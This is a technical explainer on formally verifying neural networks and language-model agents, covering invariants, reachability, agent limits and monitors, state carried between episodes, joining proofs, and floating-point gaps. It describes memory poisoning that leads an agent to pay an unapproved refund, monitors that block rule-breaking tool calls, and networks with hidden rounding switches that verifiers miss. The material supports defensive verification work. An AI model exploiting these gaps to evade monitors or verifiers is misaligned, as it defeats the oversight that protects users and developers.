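An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. "x lies between −1 and 1" is an invariant of the temperature system. It holds at the start, where x = 0. If it holds at one step, 0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding w gives the next x, which lies between −1 and 1. This argument proves that the system is safe however long it runs.

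The proof still depends on its assumptions. If the disturbance can reach 0.6, then x can reach 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05 in the first three steps, and the system leaves the safe range.

A property can also hold at all times without passing the test for an invariant. For example, a program with two bits of memory might alternate between 0 and 1. Its memory could also hold 2 or 3, and its code would turn a 2 into a 3 and leave a 3 unchanged. The program never reaches 2 or 3, so "the value is not 3" always holds. The property still fails the test, because the test also covers values the program never reaches, and 2 satisfies the property but is followed by 3.

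A method called k-induction, which Mary Sheeran and colleagues proposed, can often deal with such cases. It has two parts:

1. Bounded model checking shows that the first k states of every run are safe.
2. The solver shows that a safe state always follows any k consecutive safe states.

With k = 2, the proof about the alternating program succeeds. The only safe state that can lead to 3 is 2, and no state leads to 2, so two consecutive safe states never come before a 3. *Beyond k-induction* (2019) explains that assuming the property for more steps makes the case to check less general and the proof more likely to succeed.

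This can still fail for every k. If the code allowed a 2 to stay 2 for any number of steps before becoming 3, the violation could follow a sequence of safe states of any length. The engineer would then need a stronger invariant. "The value is 0 or 1" works immediately here, but finding a suitable invariant for a large program is often the hardest part of the proof.

### Neural networks in control loops

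When a neural network controls a physical system, the usual method is reachability analysis. The verifier takes a set of possible starting states, calculates a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, and repeats this for each later step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that computing these sets exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear systems with network controllers. Verifiers therefore use larger sets with a simple shape, such as boxes. If no box touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the steps checked. If a box touches it, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that part of the box.

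The excess tends to grow with the horizon because each box is computed from the previous one. Suppose a controller outputs u = −0.5x and the next state is x + u, so the true state halves at every step. A verifier that bounds x and u separately gets loose bounds for the same reason as with x − x earlier. If x is between −1 and 1, the verifier computes bounds of ±0.5 for u and therefore ±1.5 for the next state. After ten steps the bounds are about ±58, while the true state is within ±0.001.

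A verifier can also overestimate the set because of its shape. If a system turns a square by 45 degrees at each step, the square never grows, but the smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide. A verifier that replaces the set with such a box at every step has a box 32 times as wide as the original square after ten steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this wrapping error and gives it as the likely reason its verifier, CLIPPER, was slower than the tool CORA on tasks where a vehicle turns.

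CLIPPER can reduce the excess by expressing later states in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves how the steps depend on each other. In the example above, this gives x + u = 0.5x and the correct bounds. CLIPPER can also split the set at an intermediate step. Both approaches take more computation, and exact methods have a similar problem. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of exact sets grows with the number of ReLU nodes that can be either active or inactive. That number depends on the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps.

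Reachability analysis can sometimes prove a property for every later step, not just up to a fixed horizon. If the set calculated after one step lies inside the starting set, the starting set is an invariant. For the controller u = −0.5x, if x starts between −1 and 1, the tight bound puts it between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step, which proves that x stays within ±1 at every later step. The loose bound of ±1.5 can't prove this because it extends beyond the starting range.

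*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 such control problems. The table shows some of the results for the tool CORA.

| Task | Hidden layers of the controller | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Bring a quadrotor to a set altitude | 3 layers of 64 nodes | 50 | Verified in 33 seconds |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, standard training | 2 layers of 64 nodes | 30 | Verified in 412 seconds |
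| The same, trained for robustness | 2 layers of 64 nodes | 30 | Verified in 2 seconds |
| Keep a docking spacecraft within a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 nodes | 40 | Inconclusive |

The quadrotor result covers 5 seconds of flight from a range of starting positions and speeds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes on the same task, dividing the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each starting position and speed was one hundredth as wide. On the docking task, simulations looked stable but CORA's reachable set grew uncontrollably, and no tool solved it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit and also suggest that frequent control steps can loosen the bounds. No controller in the competition had more than a thousand nodes.

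One task uses networks similar to the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, but in a closed loop. Nine networks advise a pilot once a second on how to climb or descend, and the aircraft must avoid a near collision for ten steps. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for one of four initial climb rates and found violations for the other three. The proof assumes this rule for choosing accelerations, although the original property allows the pilot to vary them.

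Controllers that work from images have been analyzed over much shorter horizons. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system whose camera images came from an image generator. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and unrolled the system for at most three control steps, or 0.15 seconds, which left 3,868 cells unsettled. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, and 1,105 of them needed no analysis of the network because drag would slow the car enough to prevent a collision even if the network never braked.

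### Risk that builds up over steps

Some guarantees allow a small probability of failure at each step. The chance of at least one failure in a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not the failures are independent. If each step has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a run of 50 steps has at most a 0.5% chance of failing. For a run of 10,000 steps, this upper limit reaches 100% and so guarantees nothing.

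If each step has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure regardless of what happened before, the steps' probabilities of safety can be multiplied, as with the turns of a conversation. The chance of failure over n steps is then at most 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, slightly less than the n/10,000 from adding the per-step bounds.

| Steps | Failure bound from adding | Failure bound if each step's limit holds after any safe history |
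|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

A developer can keep the total risk over 10,000 steps to at most 1% by showing that each step has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Dividing the work into shorter runs does not reduce the total risk by itself, since 200 runs of 50 steps are still 10,000 steps.

The bound also has to apply to later steps. Tests that always start with an empty conversation give little evidence about step 40, when the model is reading a long record of its own earlier actions.

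### Limits on generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, so limiting the number of tokens limits the number of steps. The set of possible responses is then finite, but usually far too large to search completely. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method can examine every sequence above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model than their method, BEAVER, which examines the most likely sequences first. But BEAVER treats a response as finished when it reaches the maximum length, 32 tokens in their tests, so its bounds do not cover harmful text that would begin after that point.

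*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), an earlier paper by the team that analysed the manufacturing planner, applies bounded model checking to ordinary text. At each step, the method keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k. All other continuations go into an end state that the checker does not examine further. The checker then calculates the exact probability of, for example, biased text within this reduced set.

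With α = 0.9, the Gemma model needs three tokens per step on average. Three choices at each of ten steps give only 59,049 texts, which are easy to search. However, the omitted probability accumulates over the steps, as risk does. If every step keeps 90% of the probability, the examined texts have a combined probability of only 35% after ten tokens. Even if none of them is biased, the probability of a biased text could be up to 65%. Reducing the unexamined probability to 1% would require an α of about 0.999 and many more texts.

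### Limits on agents

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly asks a model what to do next, carries out that action with a tool such as a payment system, and returns the result to the model. Developers can limit how many tokens the agent uses, how many tools it calls, how long it runs and which actions it may take. If the surrounding program enforces these limits and the model cannot change them, some guarantees follow without any analysis of the model.

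| Limit | What it guarantees by itself | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens in total | The model stops writing | The text contains instructions for an attack |
| 20 tool calls | The agent takes at most 20 actions through its tools | The first call deletes a database |
| 10 minutes of running time | The agent's own process stops | A job that the agent started elsewhere keeps running |
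| Only reading files and sending email | The agent uses no other tool | The agent emails a confidential file |

The first three limits guarantee that something ends, and the second also caps the number of actions, but none of them guarantees that any action is harmless. To limit harm, the developer has to combine the cap with a limit on each action. For example, if the agent can make at most 20 payments and the payment tool rejects any amount over £50, the agent can spend at most £1,000.

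The count must include the actions of everything the agent starts. If each of its 20 calls can start another agent with its own limit of 20 calls, the agent's limit permits 400 further actions, and more if those agents can start others. A limit can also cause harm by stopping the agent partway through a task. For example, if the agent is stopped after cancelling a customer's flight but before booking the replacement, the customer is left without a flight.

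Proving that the actions themselves follow a set of rules takes a description of what each tool does. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, give every tool a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. A language model drafts these contracts and the rules for sequences of calls, and people check them. For each task, the agent first writes a plan in a small programming language. An automated verifier then checks three things before the agent calls any tool:

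1. Every call meets the conditions in the tool's contract.
2. The plan cannot get stuck before reaching an end state.
3. Every possible path through the plan obeys the rules.

In one example, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. The verifier rejects a plausible plan that looks up the booking, checks its age and then cancels it, because one path reaches the cancellation without checking whether the customer has flown.

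A verified plan was not enough to prevent violations, because the model can depart from the plan while carrying it out and the verifier does not always finish. A trial on 50 airline tasks added the parts of the system one at a time, ending with a monitor that checks each call against the contracts and rules and blocks any that violate them.

| Configuration | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
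|---|---:|---:|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| Plan with verification | 10 | 24 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 12 | 22 |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 |

The full system had no violations in 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with any of four models. This is expected because the monitor blocks calls that break the same rules the researchers use to count violations. The result is evidence that the monitor is reliable, but not that the rules are right. The researchers had to correct some badly written rules and add missing ones while auditing the results.

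The plans contribute more to finishing the task. With Claude Opus 4.6, the full system completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Plans also help when an agent must do something later, such as read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a forbidden call, but blocking cannot make the agent take that later step. The verifier can check in advance that every successful path through the plan includes it.

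These plans are fairly short, with a median of eight states in one airline test. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. The number of states becomes too large to check as plans get longer and the set of possible actions grows.

### State carried between episodes

Developers often divide an agent's work into episodes, such as one customer request or one working day, and prove that each is safe. These proofs usually assume that nothing carries over from earlier episodes. For example, the program from the first section that counts down from 0.9 provably stays at or above 0.8 for ten steps. If it stores its final value and starts the next episode from there instead of from 0.9, it falls below 0.8 on the first step.

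An agent's memory can cause the same failure in a less obvious way. Suppose a shopping agent reads the sentence "Refunds for this customer are already approved" on a web page on Monday and saves it as a note. It issues no refund that day, so Monday's episode breaks no rule. On Tuesday a new episode begins with the note in memory, and the agent pays a refund that nobody approved. If both proofs assumed an empty memory, neither covers Tuesday's episode.

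The environment can change too, even when the agent remembers nothing. An agent may relax the access settings on a folder in one episode, then save a confidential file there in the next, assuming the folder is private. Other people and programs can also change the settings.

Rules about the order of actions have a related weakness. The airline rule in Soteria requires the agent to check that the customer has not flown before it cancels a booking, but the formal version sets no limit on how old that check can be. If the agent pauses after the check, the flight may leave before the cancellation. A rule that allows one refund per booking can fail for the opposite reason, because the monitor's record does not go back far enough. If the monitor reads only the record of the current task, it will allow a second refund in a new task unless something else, such as the refund tool's contract, prevents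 it.

To link episodes, the developer needs an invariant that treats a whole episode as one step. Let S be the set of starting states that the proof covers, where a state includes the agent's memory, its files and permissions, and every outside fact on which the proof relies. All episodes are safe if these three conditions hold:

1. The first episode starts in S.
2. Every episode that starts in S is safe and ends in some set of states E, wherever it stops.
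3. Anything that can happen between episodes turns each state in E into a state in S.

The words "wherever it stops" matter because a limit on time or tool calls can end an episode halfway through a task. The unfinished state then belongs to E, and the next episode must be able to start safely from it.

The temperature system shows how the choice of S affects the proof. A ten-step proof that starts only from x = 0 does not extend to the next episode, because the first may end with x at 0.999. If the proof covers every start between −1 and 1, each episode also ends in that range, so the proof applies to the next one as long as x stays in the range between episodes.

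A developer can meet the third condition by erasing the memory and restoring the files from a fixed copy before each episode. This removes whatever the agent had learned, and it cannot undo an email or a payment already sent. The developer can also test the state at the start and refuse to run if it lies outside S, but this works only for facts the system can observe. A third option is to enlarge S by proving safety for any memory content. For the shopping agent, the refund tool could check the approval in the company's records instead of the agent's notes.

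Soteria's contracts do something similar within a single task. The verifier treats a reusable part of a plan as a tool with its own contract, so the conditions that hold after one part must imply those the next part requires. Extending this to whole episodes would require a contract for the stored memory and for the time between episodes, when people and other programs can act without the agent's monitor detecting them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an approach with formal rules for the integrity of memory. The approach treats the language model as a component that may return any answer, so the proof does not depend on the model handling a misleading note correctly.

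## Joining partial proofs into one

A developer may have one proof about an infusion pump for low heart rates and another for high ones, but none that covers the pump as a whole. Whether the two can be joined depends on which entries in their records agree. If only the input sets differ, the property holds on their union. The table starts with that case and then changes one more entry at a time. Unless noted otherwise, each proof shows that the pump's network never sets a dose above 5.

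| What else differs | First proof | Second proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Heart rates 40–120 | Heart rates 100–180 | Dose at most 5 for rates 40–180 |
| System | Version 1, rates 40–120 | Version 2, rates 100–180 | Nothing about either version on the whole range |
| Property | Dose at most 5, rates 40–120 | Dose at least 1, rates 100–180 | Dose between 1 and 5 for rates 100–120 |
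| Assumptions | Rates 40–120, if the sensor is accurate | Rates 100–180, if the recorded weight is right | Dose at most 5 for rates 40–180, if both assumptions hold |
| Horizon | Starting rates 40–120, 50 adjustments | Starting rates 100–180, 10 adjustments | Dose at most 5 for starting rates 40–180, 10 adjustments |

Even the first row applies only to properties that each input satisfies or violates by itself. "A heavier patient never receives a smaller dose" is not such a property, because it compares two patients. Suppose the dose is the weight in kilograms divided by 20 for patients under 60 kg, and divided by 30 for everyone else. The dose rises with weight within each group, but a patient of 59 kg receives 2.95 and a patient of 60 kg receives 2. A proof for each group would be correct, but neither would cover pairs with one patient from each group.

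When two proofs establish different properties, joining them proves almost nothing outside the overlap. For the whole range from 40 to 180, the two proofs in the third row establish only that the dose is at most 5 or at least 1, which is true of every number.

Proofs about two systems can support a joint guarantee if the developer combines them into a third system. Suppose one filter provably rejects every harmful prompt in set A, and another does the same for set B. A system that rejects a prompt whenever either filter rejects it will reject every harmful prompt in A or B. However, combining the filters this way weakens the guarantee that harmless prompts are accepted. If each filter provably accepts its own list of harmless prompts, the proofs guarantee that the combined system accepts only those that appear on both lists, and it may reject the rest.

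Developers can sometimes reuse part of an old proof for a new version of a program. In a technical report on a method called conditional model checking, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) suggest reusing earlier results to speed up verification after a small change. This requires knowing which parts of the program the change doesn't affect. Retraining a neural network usually changes every weight, leaving no part unaffected. The developer then needs a new proof or a proven limit on how far the old and new networks' outputs can differ. If they differ by at most 0.2 on every covered input, a proven limit of 5 on the old network's output becomes a limit of 5.2 for the new one.

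When two proofs cover different inputs, the joint guarantee requires the assumptions of both, so those assumptions must be compatible. If one proof assumes that weights arrive in kilograms and the other assumes pounds, no pump satisfies both, and the joint guarantee never applies. When two proofs cover the same inputs, the property holds if either proof's assumptions hold. For example, if one proof assumes that the backup battery is connected and the other assumes that it is not, the property holds whether or not the battery is connected.

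Proofs about two consecutive periods combine into a proof about the whole span only if the first period provably ends in a state that the second proof covers, as with the episodes in the previous section.

### Conditional model checking

A model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states for violations, normally has three outcomes: the program is correct, the program is faulty, or the tool has failed. A tool that runs out of time may have verified most of the program, but it reports nothing that another tool can use. *Conditional Model Checking* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) proposed that a model checker should always return a condition Ψ. The program meets its specification as long as it stays in states that satisfy Ψ. For a complete proof, Ψ is "true". Otherwise, the next tool has to check only the states that don't satisfy Ψ.

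One of their examples is a program with two branches. The first counts up from an arbitrary number, then checks that the counter is at least 1,000,000. The second multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the result is at least 5. Two standard analyses each fail on a different branch. Predicate analysis tracks relations such as i ≥ 1,000,000, so it can verify the counter, but the version they used cannot handle the product of two variables. Explicit-value analysis tracks actual numbers, so it finds 30 immediately, but it would have to follow the counter through a huge number of steps.

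If predicate analysis runs first, its condition marks the first branch as verified and leaves only the check on the product. Explicit-value analysis can then skip the counter and finish the proof.

The main experiment used 85 C programs, according to slides from Beyer's research group, SoSy-Lab (2018). A program counted as solved if the tool proved it correct or found its bug within 15 minutes.

| Method | Programs solved |
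|---|---:|
| Explicit-value analysis alone | 38 |
| Predicate analysis alone | 58 |
| Explicit-value analysis, then predicate analysis | 51 |
| The same, with the first analysis limited to 100 seconds | 67 |
| The same, with the condition passed to the second analysis | 75 |

Without a time limit, the sequence did worse than predicate analysis alone because the first analysis used up too much of the time. Passing the condition to the second analysis solved a net eight more programs than the best plain sequence, in 56% of the time. In one case, the first analysis stopped without finishing after 7 seconds, predicate analysis alone was still unfinished after 15 minutes, and the combination took 150 seconds. Passing the condition also lost seven programs that the plain sequence solved, because the condition was so detailed that it gave the second analysis more work.

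This approach also makes bounded proofs easier to use. Beyer and colleagues point out that engineers often reject bounded model checking as a verification method because it ignores longer runs. Including the bound in the condition makes the result sound and leaves the longer runs for the next tool.

According to the survey *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019), the method's adoption was slowed because few verifiers could read such conditions. Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues (2018), in *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers*, solved this with a reducer, which takes the original program and the condition, removes what the first tool has covered, and outputs a residual program that any verifier can check. The residual program must contain every run that the condition does not cover and no run that the original lacks. Keeping covered runs only wastes time, so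 the reducer may even return the whole program. Dropping an uncovered run makes the join invalid, because no tool will have checked that run.

For a neural network, the list of pieces that branch and bound has not settled can play the same role. A second verifier can start from that list instead of the full input set.

A condition can still omit an assumption that the proof needs. In an example from the reducer paper, a program flips the sign of any negative number it receives and then checks that the result is not negative. The verifier's condition marks this branch as verified without further assumptions. But 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest one has no positive counterpart. On most machines, flipping its sign returns the same negative number, and the check fails. The proof is valid only if this overflow never happens.

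### Explicit assumptions

Many practical checkers deliberately make assumptions like this to run faster or raise fewer false alarms. They may ignore overflow, follow a loop for only one or two iterations, or assume that two names refer to different objects. In *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012) had checkers write each assumption into the program where they make it, and mark each property they verify with the assumptions they used.

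If a checker has verified property P under assumptions a₁, a₂ and a₃, a later tool has to prove only this:

(a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ a₃) ∨ P

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the later tool can show either that all three assumptions hold or that P holds anyway. If several checkers have verified P under different assumptions, it is enough to show that all of one checker's assumptions hold, but not enough to show half of one checker's and half of another's.

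One example is a function that takes two cells, each holding a nonzero number. If the numbers have the same sign, it flips the sign of the first. It then returns their product, which should be negative. For 3 and 4, it returns −12. A widely used checker gives no warning, but it assumes that the cells are different and that neither of the two multiplications overflows.

Both kinds of assumption can be false. If the caller passes the same cell twice and it contains 3, flipping the sign changes both numbers, and the result is −3 × −3 = 9. If two separate cells each contain 65,536, the product is −4,294,967,296, which becomes 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A test generator by itself found only the first error. With the assumptions written into the program, it also searched for inputs that violate them and found both errors.

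In a trial on a library of list operations, the method reduced the number of tests by 58% to 66%, because the test generator could skip fully verified functions. Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz later worked on steering test generation towards unverified runs in *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*. Neither a list of assumptions nor a condition covers bugs in the checker, since it cannot record assumptions that its developers do not know it makes.

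### Cascades of certified classifiers

A join can fail even if every certificate in it is correct and every assumption holds. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this failure in cascades, which another team had used to certify answers for more images.

Each classifier in a cascade has its own sound certifier. For a given image, the certifier tries to prove that no change of size ε or less alters that classifier's answer. The cascade tries the classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer and its certificate. If no answer is certified, it returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate.

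Two classifiers are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the input is a single number and ε is 1. Classifier A, which comes first, outputs "yield" for inputs below 2 and "stop" for inputs of 2 or more. Classifier B always outputs "stop".

| Input | Classifier A | Classifier B | Cascade |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | "Yield", not certified (the answer changes 0.8 away) | "Stop", certified | "Stop", certified |
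| 0.8 | "Yield", certified (the answer changes 1.2 away) | "Stop", certified | "Yield", certified |

Under the cascade's certificate at 1.2, no change of up to 1 should alter the answer, but a change of 0.4, to 0.8, turns "stop" into "yield". B's certificate at 1.2 and A's at 0.8 are both correct, but the rule that switches between A and B has no certificate. That rule depends on whether A's certifier succeeds, which can change within the distance ε.

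The certified property compares outputs for neighbouring inputs, like the rule about heavier patients. A proof about the cascade would therefore have to cover every classifier that the switching rule could select for nearby inputs. The pump with a range check and a fallback does not have this problem, because "the dose is at most 5" concerns one output at a time.

Mangal and colleagues tested 15 cascades that the other team had trained to classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They searched for permitted changes to the images that would alter a cascade's answer. One digit cascade gave correct, certified answers on 96.33% of test images (the paper's abstract gives 97%). The search found counterexamples for 88.71% of those images, which reduced the accuracy to 11.17%. The best single classifier in that cascade gave correct, certified answers on 95.54%, so the cascade's apparent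 gain was less than one percentage point.

Another digit cascade had the highest share of false certificates, 88.87%. For the colour photographs, the search disproved 3% to 18% of the certificates. The results show only 7 of the 15 cascades with accuracy under attack below the certified accuracy of their best single member, although the paper's introduction says this is almost always the case. The true number could be higher, since the search may have missed some counterexamples.

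### Voting ensembles

Mangal and colleagues also prove that a form of voting is sound. Each classifier has a share of the votes, and the answer with the most votes wins. The result is certified only if the certified votes for the winner exceed the sum of two numbers:

- all votes from classifiers without a certificate for this input, whatever their answer
- the certified votes for any one rival answer.

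When several classifiers vote on an input, those with a certificate cannot change their answers within distance ε of that input. The others can, and in the worst case they all switch to the same rival answer. If the winning answer would still lead after that, it leads for every input within ε.

Suppose three of five classifiers have certificates for "stop", one has a certificate for "yield", and one has no certificate. "Stop" has three certified votes and "yield" could have at most two, so the result is certified. In the two-classifier example, the vote gives no certificate at 1.2 because "stop" has one certified vote there and A's uncertified vote could go to a rival.

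Voting increases certified accuracy only if the sets of images that the classifiers certify overlap by the right amount. In a thought experiment by Mangal and colleagues, three classifiers are each certified and accurate on 50 of 100 images, and 75 images have two certified votes. The vote then certifies all 75. If each classifier were certified and accurate on 33 images that the others were not, the vote would certify none, because one certified vote cannot outweigh two uncertified ones.

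In their tests on real classifiers, voting never had a higher certified accuracy than the best single member. The classifiers from the cascades had too little overlap in the images they could certify, because each had learned from the images that earlier ones could not certify. Classifiers trained separately on the same images had too much overlap. When the team searched for the best division of votes in the cascades, nearly all the votes went to one classifier. Voting is a sound way to join partial proofs, but it has not yet provided the extra coverage that made cascades attractive.

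### Two kinds of change at once

A developer may have two certificates for the same network and photograph, one for rotations of up to 10 degrees and another for brightness changes of up to 20%. Neither certificate covers an image changed in both ways, and the network can fail on such an image even when both changes are small.

Suppose the network misreads a sign whenever the rotation in degrees times the brightness change in per cent exceeds 40. Either change alone gives a product of 0, so both certificates are correct. But a rotation of 5 degrees and a brightness change of 10%, each half of what its certificate allows, give a product of 50, and the network misreads the sign.

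Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analysed attackers who split a fixed budget between two kinds of pixel noise. A linear classifier that resists each kind alone also resists any such mixture, because the effects add. If the full amount of either noise lowers the correct answer's score by at most 1, half of each lowers it by at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. An attacker who uses the full amount of both could lower the score by 2.

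The result does not extend to rotation, which moves pixels instead of adding to their values. Tramèr and Boneh prove that a classifier can resist noise and rotation separately but fail against a mixture of them. They also describe a task for which a nonlinear classifier can resist two kinds of noise separately, but no classifier can resist all their mixtures.

To cover both changes, a verifier has to check an input set in which they vary together, which takes more computation. If the verifier has to divide each range into ten pieces, the separate proofs need 20 pieces in total and the joint proof may need 100. With a third kind of change, the joint proof may need 1,000.

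The way two language model defences are connected can determine whether they cover a combination of attacks. Suppose erase-and-check covers harmful requests with up to 20 tokens added at the end, and a smoothed detector covers harmful requests with up to two substituted tokens. If the defences run side by side, neither certificate covers a request with both changes, but erase-and-check does cover it if it uses the smoothed detector as its filter. One of the shortened prompts it checks is missing exactly the added tokens, and the detector provably flags that prompt because it contains at most two substitutions. This takes up to 21 runs of an already slow detector.

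### Contracts between components

When one component's output is another's input, the proofs form a chain. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component a contract, which states that if the component's input satisfies an assumption, its output satisfies a guarantee. Beyer and colleagues describe conditional model checking as an example of this principle, and Soteria's tool contracts are another. The pump might have three contracts:

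1. The sensor module passes on only heart rates from 40 to 180.
2. If the heart rate is from 40 to 180, the network requests a dose of at most 5.
3. If the network requests a dose of at most 5, the motor delivers at most 10% more than requested.

Together the contracts prove that the patient never receives more than 5.5. Each contract's guarantee has to imply the next contract's assumption. If the sensor module can pass on rates up to 200, the second contract does not apply to rates between 180 and 200, and the chain proves nothing about the dose at those rates. A fault at the interface, such as a mix-up of units, can also break a chain that is correct on paper.

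Components often depend on each other, which can make the reasoning circular. Suppose two pumps each set their rate equal to the other's. Each pump satisfies the contract that its rate stays at or below 5 if the other's does. But neither contract rules out both pumps running at 100, because each contract's assumption is then false.

A delay can make the argument valid. Suppose both pumps start at 3, and each sets its next rate to the other's current one. Both rates start at or below 5, and if both are at most 5 at one step, the contracts imply that both are at most 5 at the next. The two components therefore maintain an invariant together: neither rate ever exceeds 5. The argument requires a safe start, and each component's guarantee for a step may rely only on what the other component did at earlier steps.

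A delay does not help with properties that require something to happen eventually. Suppose two agents review payments, and each approves a payment one minute after the other has approved it. Each agent eventually approves a payment if the other does, but neither ever approves one because neither goes first.

An assurance case can be circular in the same way. A developer might accept a weak monitor because the model rarely attempts anything dangerous, and accept limited testing of the model because the monitor will catch what the tests miss. At least one of these claims needs evidence that does not depend on the other.

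### A checklist for accepting a join

A reviewer should accept a joint guarantee only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Every proof applies to the version in use. If the system switches between components or combines their answers, a proof also covers the rule for doing so.
2. The proofs establish the same property. If the property compares inputs, they also cover pairs of inputs from different sets.
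3. Every input in the claimed scope belongs to at least one proven set, including inputs that combine several kinds of change.
4. The assumptions can all hold at once, and the record lists each one that still lacks a proof.
5. Each component's guarantee implies the assumptions of the components that depend on it, and no proof relies on its own conclusion.
6. The claimed horizon is no longer than the shortest one, unless a proof connects the end of one period to the start of the next.
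7. The record describes everything that the proofs leave uncovered.

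## Checking what the proofs rest on

Several valid proofs can fail together if they depend on the same compiler, model of arithmetic or mistaken specification. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. To find where this could happen, a reviewer can compare the assumptions and trusted bases in the proofs' records and check which proofs would fail if one entry were wrong.

Suppose verifier A proves that the infusion pump's network never sets a dose above 5 for heart rates from 40 to 120, and verifier B proves the same for rates from 100 to 180. A third proof concerns a short program that runs after the network, passes on any dose of at most 5 and replaces anything else with 5.

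| If this is wrong | What the developer loses |
|---|---|
| Verifier A | The first network proof |
| Verifier B | The second network proof |
| The assumption that the network calculates with exact real numbers | Both network proofs |
| The compiler | All three proofs |
| The belief that a dose of 5 is safe | The protection from all three proofs, although they remain valid |

The third proof does not depend on exact arithmetic, because comparing a dose with 5 involves no rounding. The short program therefore protects patients from rounding errors in the network, which another verifier with the same model of arithmetic would not do.

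### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that only even ones.

A proof that assumes real-number arithmetic can be correct and still not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its results. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x and then subtracts the same number, and the specification requires an output of at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1. With real numbers, the output equals x, so the property holds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum rounds to 16,777,216 for every x in that range, so the deployed network outputs 0 and violates the property on every input the proof covers.

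A verifier can make this mistake even if it handles its own rounding carefully. Interval arithmetic stays sound on a computer by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In 64-bit arithmetic, it gives bounds of 0.5 and 1 for this network, which enclose the real-number output but not the deployed output of 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, with the same two steps in the same order, it gives 0 and 2, which enclose both.

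The order of the steps matters because rounding happens after each one. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 equals 2 from left to right. If the machine starts with 16,777,216 and adds each 1 separately, rounding removes each 1 and the final result is 0. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums among many units that work in parallel, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it can even vary between runs.

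Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then looked for the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. After tiny random adjustments to the changed image, rounding errors were enough to make the network give a wrong answer. They did this for five ways PyTorch can compute a network's layers, each of which needed its own images because it rounds differently.

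### Networks that exploit their environment

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity hid a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch is a sum like the ones above, whose result depends on the precision or order of the calculation. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on.

They ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations. They also ran the networks with order-dependent switches in eight environments that differed in library, processor and batch size.

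| Switch | Where it turned on | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---:|
| Precision | In 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, as designed | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | None of the 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

The easiest switch is the batch size, an ordinary setting. On a GPU with PyTorch, the network was almost always wrong when it processed one image at a time and almost always right when it processed ten.

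The precision result is the most worrying, because every verifier missed a failure that occurs in a standard number format. The hardest order switch is weaker evidence, since the harmful behaviour never appeared in any environment. Szász and colleagues reply that the orders a complex environment might use are hard to list, so a verifier should cover them all. They attribute the four successes on the harder switch to luck, partly because those verifiers may use wider intervals.

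Szász and colleagues also argue that guarantees about deployed networks are much harder to compute. If the machine always performs its operations in one known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Otherwise, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. They suspect but have not proved that this is NP-hard. They cite an earlier proof that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is NP-hard.

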